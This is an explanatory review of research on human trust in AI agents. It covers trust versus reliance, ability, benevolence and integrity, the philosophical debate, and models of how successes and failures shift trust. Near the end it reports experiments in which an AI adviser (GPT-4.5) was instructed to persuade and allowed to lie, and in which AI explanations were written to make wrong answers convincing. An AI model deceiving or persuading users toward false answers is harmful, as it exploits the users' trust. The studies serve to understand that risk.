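# Trust in AI agents: what empathy, past success and failure, and demonstrated capability each contribute

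## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust in AI agents is the attitude people have when they expect an agent to do what they need and stand to lose something if it does not. An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts with some autonomy towards a goal. The literature applies the word to robots, on-screen characters, chatbots and software that carries out tasks. People deciding whether to rely on an agent have at least three kinds of evidence. The first is how it treats them, including its expressed empathy, meaning behaviour that signals that it understands or shares their feelings. The second is the successes and failures they have seen from it. The third is the capability it has demonstrated apart from their own history with it.

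Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's deposit, and a chatbot tells the tenant she has ninety days to file a claim. She can act on that answer or check it with the housing office. Her trust is an attitude, the extent to which she expects the chatbot to give her what she needs, knowing that a wrong date will lose her the money. Her reliance is what she does, which here would mean acting on the date without checking it. Reliability is a fact about the chatbot, namely how often it answers questions of this kind correctly, which may differ a good deal from how often it is right about other subjects. Trustworthiness is broader and includes whatever properties would make her trust warranted, such as a sound command of housing law and a design that serves tenants rather than the landlords' association that funds it.

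Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can easily diverge. The tenant may trust the chatbot and still ring the office, because the sum is large. She may distrust it and use its date anyway, because the office is closed until Monday. She may also think it more or less trustworthy than it is, which is why *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness. The paper gives the example of interpretability. Engineers have worked to make the inner processes of AI systems easier to inspect, partly to earn trust, but the evidence on whether this raises trust is mixed.

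### Trust as an attitude that guides reliance

Most research on trust in machines starts from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). They wrote for engineers who had watched people rely on machines at the wrong times. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, so trust is only at issue when something depends on the agent.

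They connect this attitude to behaviour using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude inclines a person towards an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. The tenant believes that the chatbot was right about her lease last month, which raises her trust, so she decides to use the date it gave and then does so. Other factors can affect the later steps. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice. In their words, trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance", so seeing somebody use a machine is not enough to conclude that the person trusts it.

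Calibration is the match between how much a person relies on an agent and how reliable it is. Lee and See instead define it as the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives an older definition that puts trust closer to action. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See class this willingness as an intention. A tenant who thinks well of the chatbot but would not risk her deposit on it trusts it to a degree under Lee and See's definition, but hardly at all under the older one. Mayer and colleagues also explain why trust is more than prediction. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is entirely predictable, which makes his staff less willing to bring it to him.

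### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reviewed about two dozen earlier accounts of what makes one person willing to be vulnerable to another. They concluded that three perceived characteristics of the other person explain most of that willingness.

Ability is the set of skills that lets someone have influence in a particular domain. It is specific to that domain, so colleagues may trust a gifted analyst with technical work but not with making first contact with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the perception that the other party follows principles the truster finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, since a person may be consistently self-serving.

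Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee considering a possible mentor. A manager with great ability could help her, but may not bother. Even if the manager also has a spotless reputation for integrity, she might hesitate to confess a mistake, because a manager with no particular attachment to her could use the confession for the company's benefit. A kind manager without ability may tell the wrong people the wrong things and damage her career. A perceived lack of ability, integrity or kindness can therefore undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues treat each as a matter of degree, though, and don't specify how low one can fall before trust is lost.

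It is unclear what benevolence would mean for an autopilot. Lee and See address this by matching ability, integrity and benevolence to three kinds of information about automation. Ability corresponds to performance, meaning what the automation does and has done. Integrity corresponds to process, meaning how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence corresponds to purpose, meaning why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended. On this reading, people can have grounds for something like belief in a machine's benevolence even if it has no feelings, because the relevant intentions are its designers'.

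Suppose a chatbot told a tenant it was sorry about her landlord, it has twice been right about her lease, and its maker advertises its score on a law exam. This evidence corresponds roughly to empathy, past success and demonstrated capability.

| Ground of trust | Counterpart in automation | Evidence that bears on it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what it does | Demonstrated capability (the exam score); the record (two right answers) |
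| Integrity | Process: how it works | The record (consistency, and doing what it announced) |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it | Expressed empathy (the sympathetic reply); the record, over time |

An agent's record of past success and failure appears in every row because it can be evidence for more than one ground of trust. A run of right answers is evidence of ability. Mayer and colleagues also count consistent past actions, and a match between words and deeds, as evidence of integrity. They hold that people learn about benevolence mainly by dealing with someone over time, so they propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship and that benevolence matters more later. Lee and See add that people reason from performance to the mechanism behind it, and from the mechanism to the designers' intent. A traveller whose booking assistant recommends the most expensive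 flight five times in a row learns about its performance, and probably also draws a conclusion about whom its makers built it to serve. Expressed empathy also belongs in more than one row, since it is part of doing the job well for a counselling agent.

Research on trust between people, summarised by Lee and See, indicates that trust can be quite stable when it has several bases and quite fragile when it has only one. If this carries over to machines, a user who knows only an agent's exam score has more reason to give up on it after one bad answer than a user who also understands how it works and what it is for.

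### Cognitive and emotional trust

Research on people also divides trust by the state of the person who trusts. Cognitive trust rests on judging the other party competent and dependable, while emotional trust, which most papers call affective trust, rests on feeling secure or comfortable. The tenant may trust the chatbot because she has checked its earlier answers against her lease, or simply because she feels comfortable with it.

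Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, note that between people, cognitive trust tends to form quickly, while emotional trust holds up better under strain and after short-lived errors. To test whether people distinguish the two when the agent may be a machine, they analysed answers from 151 people in the United States. Each participant read two short scenarios about an assistant, human or AI, in a setting such as tutoring, medical diagnosis or a self-driving taxi, and rated it on 33 pairs of opposite adjectives. A factor analysis, which looks for items whose ratings rise and fall together, produced a cognitive group that ended up with eighteen pairs and an emotional group with nine.

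The two factors correlated at 0.78, so people who rated an assistant highly on one usually rated it highly on the other. Participants also judged the agent from a written description, without interacting with it, which probably makes it harder for a feeling of security to develop separately from a judgement of competence.

Six adjective pairs were dropped because they were not linked clearly enough to a single factor. Three of them, malicious–benevolent, insincere–sincere and harmful–well-intentioned, are close to the plain meaning of benevolence and integrity. Earlier researchers had disagreed about how to classify those two qualities. Shang and colleagues cite one team that combined them into a measure of emotional trust and another that counted both as cognitive. A finding about emotional trust therefore may not apply to perceived benevolence, and comparing studies of empathy requires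 checking which questions the participants answered.

### What people say and what they do

Researchers measure trust either with rating scales or by observing behaviour. The scales that Everett and colleagues compare have between three and forty items. A widely used twelve-item scale combines statements about performance ("The system is reliable") and morality ("The system has integrity") without separate subscales. The sixteen-item Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust scores reliability and capability separately from sincerity and ethicality. Many scales also fail to separate perceived trustworthiness ("Is ChatGPT reliable?") from trust ("Do you trust ChatGPT?"). Two papers that both report an effect on trust may therefore have measured different things.

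In a typical behavioural experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the agent's answer, and may then revise their own. Agreement is the share of final answers that match the agent's. Switching counts only the cases where the participant first answered differently and then adopted the agent's answer. It is the stricter measure, because a person and an agent can agree simply by both being right. Delegation means choosing to hand the whole task to the agent. Some researchers instead use the trust game from economics, in which a player sends money to a partner and hopes to get some back. Everett and colleagues doubt that the game transfers well to AI, since an AI system is unlikely to value money as a human partner does.

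Questionnaires and behavioural measures can give different results for the same agent. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025), a review of 53 studies of human-like agents, describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019) in which people worked on tasks with advice from an agent that appeared as a computer, a virtual character or a human. Participants tended to report more trust when the agent looked more human, but whether they took the advice depended mainly on its quality and not on the agent's appearance. Most of the studies in the review relied on participants' own reports, so this part of the literature is likely to over-represent conclusions that a human appearance builds trust.

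Everett and colleagues also point to research in which people say they trust a system but do not use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. They cite a cross-cultural preprint whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. For judging whether an agent will mislead its users, the users' behaviour is a better guide than their stated trust, because a wrong answer does harm when somebody acts on it. However, behaviour has causes other than trust. For example, a participant who changes their answer may have been guessing the first time.

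### The dispute over whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think that research of this kind has misnamed its subject. Their case goes back to Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, who was writing about people. To trust someone, on her account, is to rely on their good will. Relying only on their habits, their fears or their greed is something else. Shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food on the shelves may have no choice but to keep buying from the same shop, and Baier comments: "We can still rely where we no longer trust." The difference shows when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one day they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them. (Philosophers use "reliance" here for an attitude of counting on something as well as for behaviour.)

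Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, an opponent of the argument that others have built on this distinction, reconstructs it as follows:

1. Genuine trust requires reliability plus some further component, X.
2. Robots and AI systems lack X.
3. So the notion of trust does not apply to people's relations with them.
4. Reliability is the more suitable concept for those relations.

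Most of the weight falls on what X is, and on whether trust really is reliability with something added.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives the fullest answer to the first question. He divides trust into five components: the truster (1) is confident that the other party will do a certain thing, (2) believes the other party is competent to do it, (3) is vulnerable to the other party's actions, (4) may feel betrayed if the other party fails, and (5) believes the other party acts from a certain kind of motive. Ryan grants that AI can meet the first three. He argues that it fails the fourth because people feel disappointed, not betrayed, when a lift or computer breaks down.

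Ryan considers two proposals about motive. The first is good will, but he objects that a program that feels nothing cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. The second is a commitment to doing what one ought to do, which requires a party that can bear responsibility and blame. Ryan insists that the people and companies who develop and deploy AI must bear both. Part of his worry is practical, because calling the machine trustworthy lets its makers shift the blame onto it.

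A thinner account treats trust as just a prediction from past behaviour, regardless of motive. AI can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan denies that the account describes trust. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his conduct, but it seems wrong to say that they trust him. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, similarly concludes that patients may rely on medical AI systems but cannot trust them. Lee and See's definition mentions neither betrayal nor motive, so by Ryan's standard it too describes a form of reliance.

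Safdari attacks the idea that trust begins with reliability at all. In an earlier paper, Safdari (2023), in *From Basic Empathy to Basic Trust in Human-Robot Relation*, distinguishes secondary trust, which a person reaches by weighing evidence, from basic trust, which is a relation the person experiences. The positive argument then has these premises:

1. People respond to some robots and AI systems with a basic empathy, and so perceive them as minded others or something close to it ("otheroids", in Safdari's coinage).
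2. A relation with an otheroid already holds the seeds of trust, as a relation with a mere tool does not.
3. A long and rich history of interaction can grow those seeds into a basic form of trust.

The empathy in the first premise is the human's empathy for the machine, not the empathy a chatbot expresses towards its user. But a chatbot that expresses empathy may well encourage its user to empathize with it.

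Ryan in effect replies to this when he discusses a related proposal by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who allows for "quasi trust" in machines that appear to people as social others. Ryan answers that people can say they trust such machines, but that the trust is misplaced. He concedes more here than he seems to intend, because misplaced trust is still trust, as it is when people trust a swindler. If trust in a chatbot is misplaced in the same way, the trust is real but the chatbot is not trustworthy. To keep his stronger conclusion, Ryan needs to show that a swindler, who could have had good will, differs in the relevant way from a machine, which could not. That is reasonable to believe, but the comparison with lifts and computers does not establish it, since people do not ordinarily perceive a lift as someone. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) sensibly separates the questions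 of whether people can trust robots, whether robots can be trustworthy, and whether people should trust them.

Another option is to drop good will from the definition of trust. The Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* describes Thi Nguyen's proposal that trust can be an unquestioning attitude. A climber trusts her rope, for example, when she relies on it without asking whether it will hold. The proposal applies easily to machines and describes a user who has stopped checking an agent's work, but it explains less about why people would feel hurt by a failure. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, offers four tests for choosing between such accounts: a concept of trust should distinguish it from reliance, have explanatory strength, track people's emotional responses and make sense of distrust. The last test is difficult for accounts that reserve trust for people, because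 a driver who says she does not trust her navigation app seems to mean more than that she has stopped using it.

Experiments on what leads people to trust agents can go ahead before the philosophical debate is settled. Everett and colleagues argue that even if the philosophers are right about machines, whether people treat machines as things they can trust is a separate question. The evidence suggests that they do. People apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them. Participants in one preprint found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, observe that users attribute mental states to language models, including emotions and consciousness, often against expert opinion, and that this may affect their trust. If the ninety days turn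 out to be thirty, the tenant may well feel that the chatbot has let her down. On Ryan's view she would be mistaken, but the feeling could still determine whether she uses the chatbot again.

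## How a run of successes and failures changes trust

People often learn an agent's record one outcome at a time, and each outcome can change how much they trust it. Engineers studying process control measured this decades ago. Muir applied to machines an account of trust between people, in which trust develops gradually through predictability, dependability and faith. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes a later experiment by Lee and Moray, in which participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Lee and Moray calculated each rating from the previous rating, how well the task had gone and whether the automation had failed.

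Most later researchers asked about trust only once, at the end of an experiment, so they couldn't see how trust changed during it. Two people may both rate their trust 6 out of 10, one after a string of disappointments and the other after growing steadily more confident, and the next failure may affect them differently.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple way to calculate how trust moves. Each person carries two running totals, *a* for evidence in the agent's favour and *b* for evidence against it. Trust is the favourable share:

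trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. For most people, the amount added for a failure is larger. The starting totals represent what the person believed before seeing the agent act. The model is named after the Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose average is *a* / (*a* + *b*). The curve narrows as the totals grow, so large totals represent a settled opinion.

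Suppose the tenant with the withheld deposit starts at *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. Each right answer from the chatbot adds 1 to *a*, and each wrong answer adds 3 to *b*.

| What the tenant has just seen | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Five right answers | 7 | 1 | 0.875 |
| One wrong answer | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 21 more right answers | 28 | 4 | 0.875 |
| A second wrong answer | 28 | 7 | 0.80 |

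The first wrong answer leaves her trust slightly below where it started, and she needs 21 right answers to bring it back to 0.875. A second wrong answer at that point lowers her trust by only 0.075, because she now has much more evidence behind her opinion. Recovery would still take another 21 right answers, since trust of 0.875 requires *a* to be seven times *b*.

If the agent succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust in this model approaches *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*), where *s* and *f* are the weights of a success and a failure. With equal weights, this is simply *r*. With the tenant's weights, her trust in a chatbot that is right nine times in ten approaches 0.75. If she also treats her trust score as an estimate of reliability, she will keep underrating the chatbot however long she uses it. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect where trust ends, because *a* and *b* are only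 sums.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat detector was 70, 80 or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings by fitting the model to the other 38 people, then adjusting it using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model, both simplified to use the same information. For most participants, the fitted weights were larger for failures than for successes. However, a model can predict well overall even if one of its assumptions is wrong, so each assumption needs its own test.

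### Do failures weigh more than successes?

Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, asked 50 licensed pharmacists to check whether the pills in a photographed vial matched a prescription. An image-recognition system helped them in two blocks of 100 trials and was right 79 times in each block. After every trial, the pharmacists learned whether they and the system had been right, then rated their trust from 0 to 100. On average, trust changed by 3.0 points when the system had been right and by 15.8 points when it had been wrong.

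That ratio of more than five to one doesn't show that the pharmacists gave a failure five times the weight of a success, because the system was right almost four times as often as it was wrong. For trust just to stay level, the average fall had to be almost four times the average rise. The Beta model gives a similar result even if the tenant weighs successes and failures equally, at 1 each. At *a* = 7 and *b* = 1, a right answer raises her trust by 0.014 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.097, because she already expects success and learns little from one more. An observer who weighs successes and failures equally would therefore still show much of the familiar pattern, in which trust builds slowly and falls quickly, when the agent is mostly reliable.

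The pharmacists also reacted differently to different failures, which the Beta model cannot represent because it gives every failure the same weight. Trust fell by 18.1 points when a pharmacist had correctly accepted the pills and the system then interrupted to disagree. It fell by 16.0 points when the system showed the same kind of mistake from the start. When the pharmacist had wrongly rejected the pills and the system silently agreed, trust fell by only 10.8 points, perhaps because the two shared the blame. The last figure is based on very few cases, and Kim and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because the pharmacists' own decisions determined which situation they faced. The system was normally 98.5% accurate, but the researchers had chosen images that would produce more errors. A rare error in everyday use might shock users more.

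### Responding to surprise

If people learn little from a success they expected, then what moves trust may be the gap between expectation and outcome, which psychologists call a prediction error. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on conditioning, states this as:

new trust = old trust + rate × (outcome − old trust)

Here the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the rate sets how quickly the person learns. The Beta model can be rearranged into a version of this rule with a rate of *w* / (*a* + *b* + *w*), where *w* is the weight of the latest outcome. That rate shrinks as the totals *a* and *b* grow, while the basic rule's rate stays constant.

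In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) used a prediction-error model to study 200 people over 50 trials each. On each trial, an AI reported which colour of moving dots was most numerous and how confident it was. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally numerous, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. Some participants saw an overconfident AI and others an underconfident one.

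With the overconfident AI, the fitted learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after the AI's errors and 0.29 after its successes. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after successes. The asymmetry reversed because a success now revealed more, by showing that the AI was better than it claimed. This counts against the idea that people give failure a fixed extra weight. The evidence is indirect, though, because the learning rates come from a single fitted model that Li and Steyvers did not compare with other models. Their participants were also marking an AI's answers for a cent apiece, which is quite different from depending on it.

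*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports a compatible result from a deepfake-detection task. Participants' willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust in it, which changed over time based on how capable they expected it to be.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides a more direct check with a larger data set. It reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people each completed ten trials in grammar, ten in travel planning and ten in answering questions about images. On each trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they believed the AI would be correct in future. This measures belief about reliability, which is only part of trust. The further the outcome was from a participant's previous rating, the more likely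 they were to change that rating. An increase of one standard deviation in this gap raised the odds of a change by about a third.

Successes were slightly less likely than failures to change people's reported trust, even when both were equally surprising. People may therefore weigh failures modestly more. But Biswas and colleagues note that someone already near the top of the scale has little room to move up, which could also explain the difference.

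### Reports that do not move at all

Participants in this experiment did not change their reports in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. This complicates the usual measure of how fast people learn, which compares the change they report with the change required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. A slope of 1 means that they change their reports as much as the rule requires. The slope was 0.949 in the trials where participants changed their reports, but 0.494 across all trials, which on its own would suggest that people learn at half speed.

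Two hypothetical tenants should both raise their reports from 60 to 68 over four right answers. One adds a point each time and ends at 64. The other stays at 60 for three answers, then moves to 64. Both average one point per answer, but the first updates weakly every time while the second usually doesn't update at all. Biswas and colleagues use the term "belief update gate" for this distinction between whether a report moves and how far it moves. They are cautious about the figure of 0.949, because counting only the trials in which a report moved probably makes people look more responsive.

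The data only partly support dividing people into those who learn from an agent's record and those who do not. Biswas and colleagues fitted a range of models to 656 sequences, each covering one person's ten trials on one task. A model with no updating fitted best in 35.5% of the sequences, but for many people it did so on one task and not on the others. AI literacy, general trust in automation and confidence in one's own answers did not predict whose sequences it would fit best.

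The participants who never changed their reports in any of the 30 trials had received feedback just as surprising as everyone else's. Their final reports missed the AI's actual accuracy by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the rest. Their beliefs may still have changed slightly, since someone whose confidence rises from 80 to 82 may see no reason to move the slider.

A smooth average curve of trust may describe few of the people it averages, because individuals respond differently. Four of Guo and Yang's 39 participants reported almost no trust in the drones throughout, whatever the drones did. Guo and Yang call them "disbelievers" and distinguish them from "oscillators", whose trust swung widely. In one condition of Li and Steyvers' experiment, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of participants failed to learn this. Fewer than 15% failed to learn in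 each of the other conditions.

### Early and late outcomes

First impressions could matter in two ways. An early outcome may change trust more when it happens, or it may have a larger effect on the final level of trust. There is good evidence for the first effect. Each further error lowered the pharmacists' trust by about 0.4 of a point less than the one before. Biswas and colleagues' participants changed about 37% of their reports in the first three trials of a task and roughly 30% after that. The Beta model predicts this pattern because its learning rate shrinks, but it also predicts that an early failure and a late one will leave trust at the same level.

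*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 364 people, who watched an AI classify 14 images. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Depending on the participant, the AI made either no false alarms or one, which was mild or severe and came first, last or at a random point. Afterwards everyone rated their trust from 1 to 5.

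Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. Averaged over severe and mild errors, trust was only slightly higher when the error came first (3.11) than when it came last (3.01). Freel and colleagues attribute the result to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight. One participant who saw the error first said the AI "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

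The evidence for a recency effect is weaker than this suggests. Individual conditions differed significantly only in the military scenario, and the significant differences there did not include the most direct comparison, between a severe error at the start and one at the end. Participants also gave their only rating straight after the final image, so those who saw an error last had no chance to see the AI recover.

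If the recency effect is real, it favours the basic prediction-error rule over the Beta model. With a constant learning rate of 0.2, an error on the first of 14 images would keep about 5% of its effect by the end, because each later outcome replaces a fifth of what came before. The pharmacists' shrinking reactions favour the Beta model instead. A learning rate that falls at first and then levels off could produce both results, but neither team tested one.

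Other findings are inconclusive. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Rossi and colleagues in which a robot's severe errors damaged trust more at the start of an interaction than at the end. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, reports that trust declined over one series of cases and stayed fairly steady over another. Which cases people see, and how convincing the wrong recommendations look, may matter as much as when the errors occur.

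### Streaks

An unbroken run of successes or failures may also change trust by more than the individual outcomes would suggest. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) report what looks like evidence of this in *When AI Persuades*. They showed 205 people a series of AI answers with explanations, many of them written to make a wrong answer persuasive, and asked them to rate their trust from 1 to 7 on each task. Average trust on the next task was 4.1 after a single "detected attack" and close to 2 after ten in a row. A longer streak without a detected attack was associated with higher trust, which rose from 4.2 to above 5.8. The rank correlation between streak length and later trust was −0.28 for streaks of detected attacks and 0.32 for streaks without one.

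However, Fan and colleagues defined these streaks by the participants' own ratings, counting 1 to 3 as detecting an attack and 5 to 7 as not detecting one. Someone who gives everything a 2 will produce a long streak of detections followed by another 2, even if the sequence hasn't affected them. The correlations probably reflect lasting differences between people at least as much as the effect of a run. Fan and colleagues conclude that trust on each task depended mainly on the explanation in front of the participant, with little carried over from earlier tasks. Average trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 over the sequence.

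A better test would give everyone the same number of successes and failures and vary only how they were grouped. Under the Beta model, the grouping should not affect the final level of trust. Runs also happen by chance. A chatbot that is right four times in five will get five questions in a row right about a third of the time.

### Experience with other agents

Most people who meet a new agent have already used another. Hafızoğlu and Sen (2018), in *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork*, studied how such experience affects trust, using a game in which a person and a software agent together had to transcribe a set number of words. Each chose how many to do without knowing the other's choice. Every word had a cost, and the two split a reward only if they reached the total, so a person who trusted the agent to do its share could transcribe fewer words and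 still expect the reward.

One agent began by doing half the work and did more after the team failed a round. The other also began with half but tended to cut its share as the game went on, and was more likely to do so when the human was doing more than half. Participants who had worked with the reliable agent began with more trust in the next agent they played with than those who had worked with the agent that cut its share.

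This is a carry-over from one agent to the next. If people had judged the new agent by contrast with the old one, a bad first partner should have made the second look better. The Beta model can account for carry-over by letting earlier agents set the starting values of *a* and *b*. It then predicts that their influence will fade as the new agent builds its own record, and Hafızoğlu and Sen cite earlier work suggesting that it does.

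An agent does not necessarily gain trust when someone else fails. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some conditions overlooked an invalid course. When an AI was present, it visibly caught the mistake. Participants trusted the adviser less after an error, even though the final schedule was always correct, but they did not trust the AI more for catching it. The experiment covered only one interaction, and the AI assisted the adviser without dealing directly with the participant, so people might give more credit to an agent they use themselves.

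### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known papers appear to conflict on whether people prefer advice from machines or from other people. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, including some mistaken ones. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

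Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

The findings are easier to reconcile given what the participants had seen. Logg and colleagues measured how people treat an algorithm before they see it fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured how seeing it fail affects them. In the Beta model, appreciation corresponds to the starting totals and aversion to the updates. Berger and colleagues' *Watch Me Improve* (2021) varied whether participants were already familiar with an adviser's performance. Participants relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, so they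 showed no initial appreciation. A difference appeared only after they had seen the advisers err.

People who expect more of an algorithm lose more trust when it makes a mistake, but this surprise alone cannot reverse their preference for it. Suppose someone's trust is 0.9 in an algorithm and 0.6 in a human, and both make an error. With a learning rate of 0.3 for each, trust falls to 0.63 in the algorithm and 0.42 in the human. The algorithm loses more trust but stays ahead, and it would stay ahead after any shared series of outcomes. People who end up preferring a human who has done worse must be counting the algorithm's errors more heavily or drawing a different conclusion from them.

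Dietvorst and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, because their participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. A person who believes this can expect a model to keep making an error that a human would learn to avoid. Berger and colleagues' results fit this account, since seeing an adviser err no longer had an effect when the adviser showed that it could learn.

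## Whether people can learn from a record without feedback

In most of the experiments described so far, participants found out after each trial whether the agent had been right, but users of AI often don't. The tenant may ask her chatbot about five clauses of her lease, get five clear answers and never learn that two were wrong. In the Beta model, neither *a* nor *b* should then change, because she doesn't know whether any of the answers was right. A record can guide her trust only if she can tell successes from failures. That usually requires feedback, meaning information from outside the agent on whether its answer was right, although people may find substitutes for it.

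### Advisers with fixed records

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people advisers with different records and varied whether they received feedback. The basic procedure was as follows:

1. Each participant answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asks which way a helium balloon moves when the car it is in accelerates (forwards). The researchers picked questions that people find hard, and participants got about half of them right.
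2. The participant discussed four of these questions with a chatbot, one at a time, and answered each again afterwards. They had originally been confident and right about two of the four, and confident and wrong about the other two.
3. Depending on the participant's group, the adviser argued for the right answer in all four conversations, in two of them or in none. In every group it agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice.
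4. In a fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer. Jones and colleagues measured how many participants switched to the adviser's answer.

The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that was instructed to persuade and allowed to lie. Participants knew only that it might not always be correct. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a little over a minute on average.

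In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, 128 students did the same tasks without seeing it. In both, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and the adviser answered it correctly about half the time. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and either to talk to the adviser or to see only a one-line hint with its answer. Its fifth question was the one the participant had been most confidently right about, so the adviser was always wrong. Experiment 4 recruited adults online, gave them all feedback, and used either GPT-5 or another participant as the adviser. Of its 386 participants, 263 received advice and the rest gave it.

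The table shows the percentage of participants who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25 | – | 6 |
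| 3: one-line hint | No | 19 | – | 16 |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

### What feedback changed

With feedback, participants in Experiment 1 followed the adviser that had always been right much more often than the one that had never been right. Without feedback, in Experiment 2, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways, but Experiment 3 found the same pattern with random assignment. Without feedback, Experiment 3 showed a 10-point gap in favour of the never-right adviser, which is small enough to be chance. The paper's abstract uses the Experiment 3 figures, which are lower than Experiment 1's because the adviser in Experiment 3 had to talk people out of answers they felt sure of.

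Feedback did not produce good calibration, though. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants took the advice of a chatbot they had just seen fail four times. About 40% would have taken it if they had switched at random in line with their low confidence. Yet participants rated their likelihood of following the chatbot's recommendations in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. Biswas and colleagues note that feedback can change what a person believes about an AI without changing how much they rely on it, and something like this seems to have happened to many participants.

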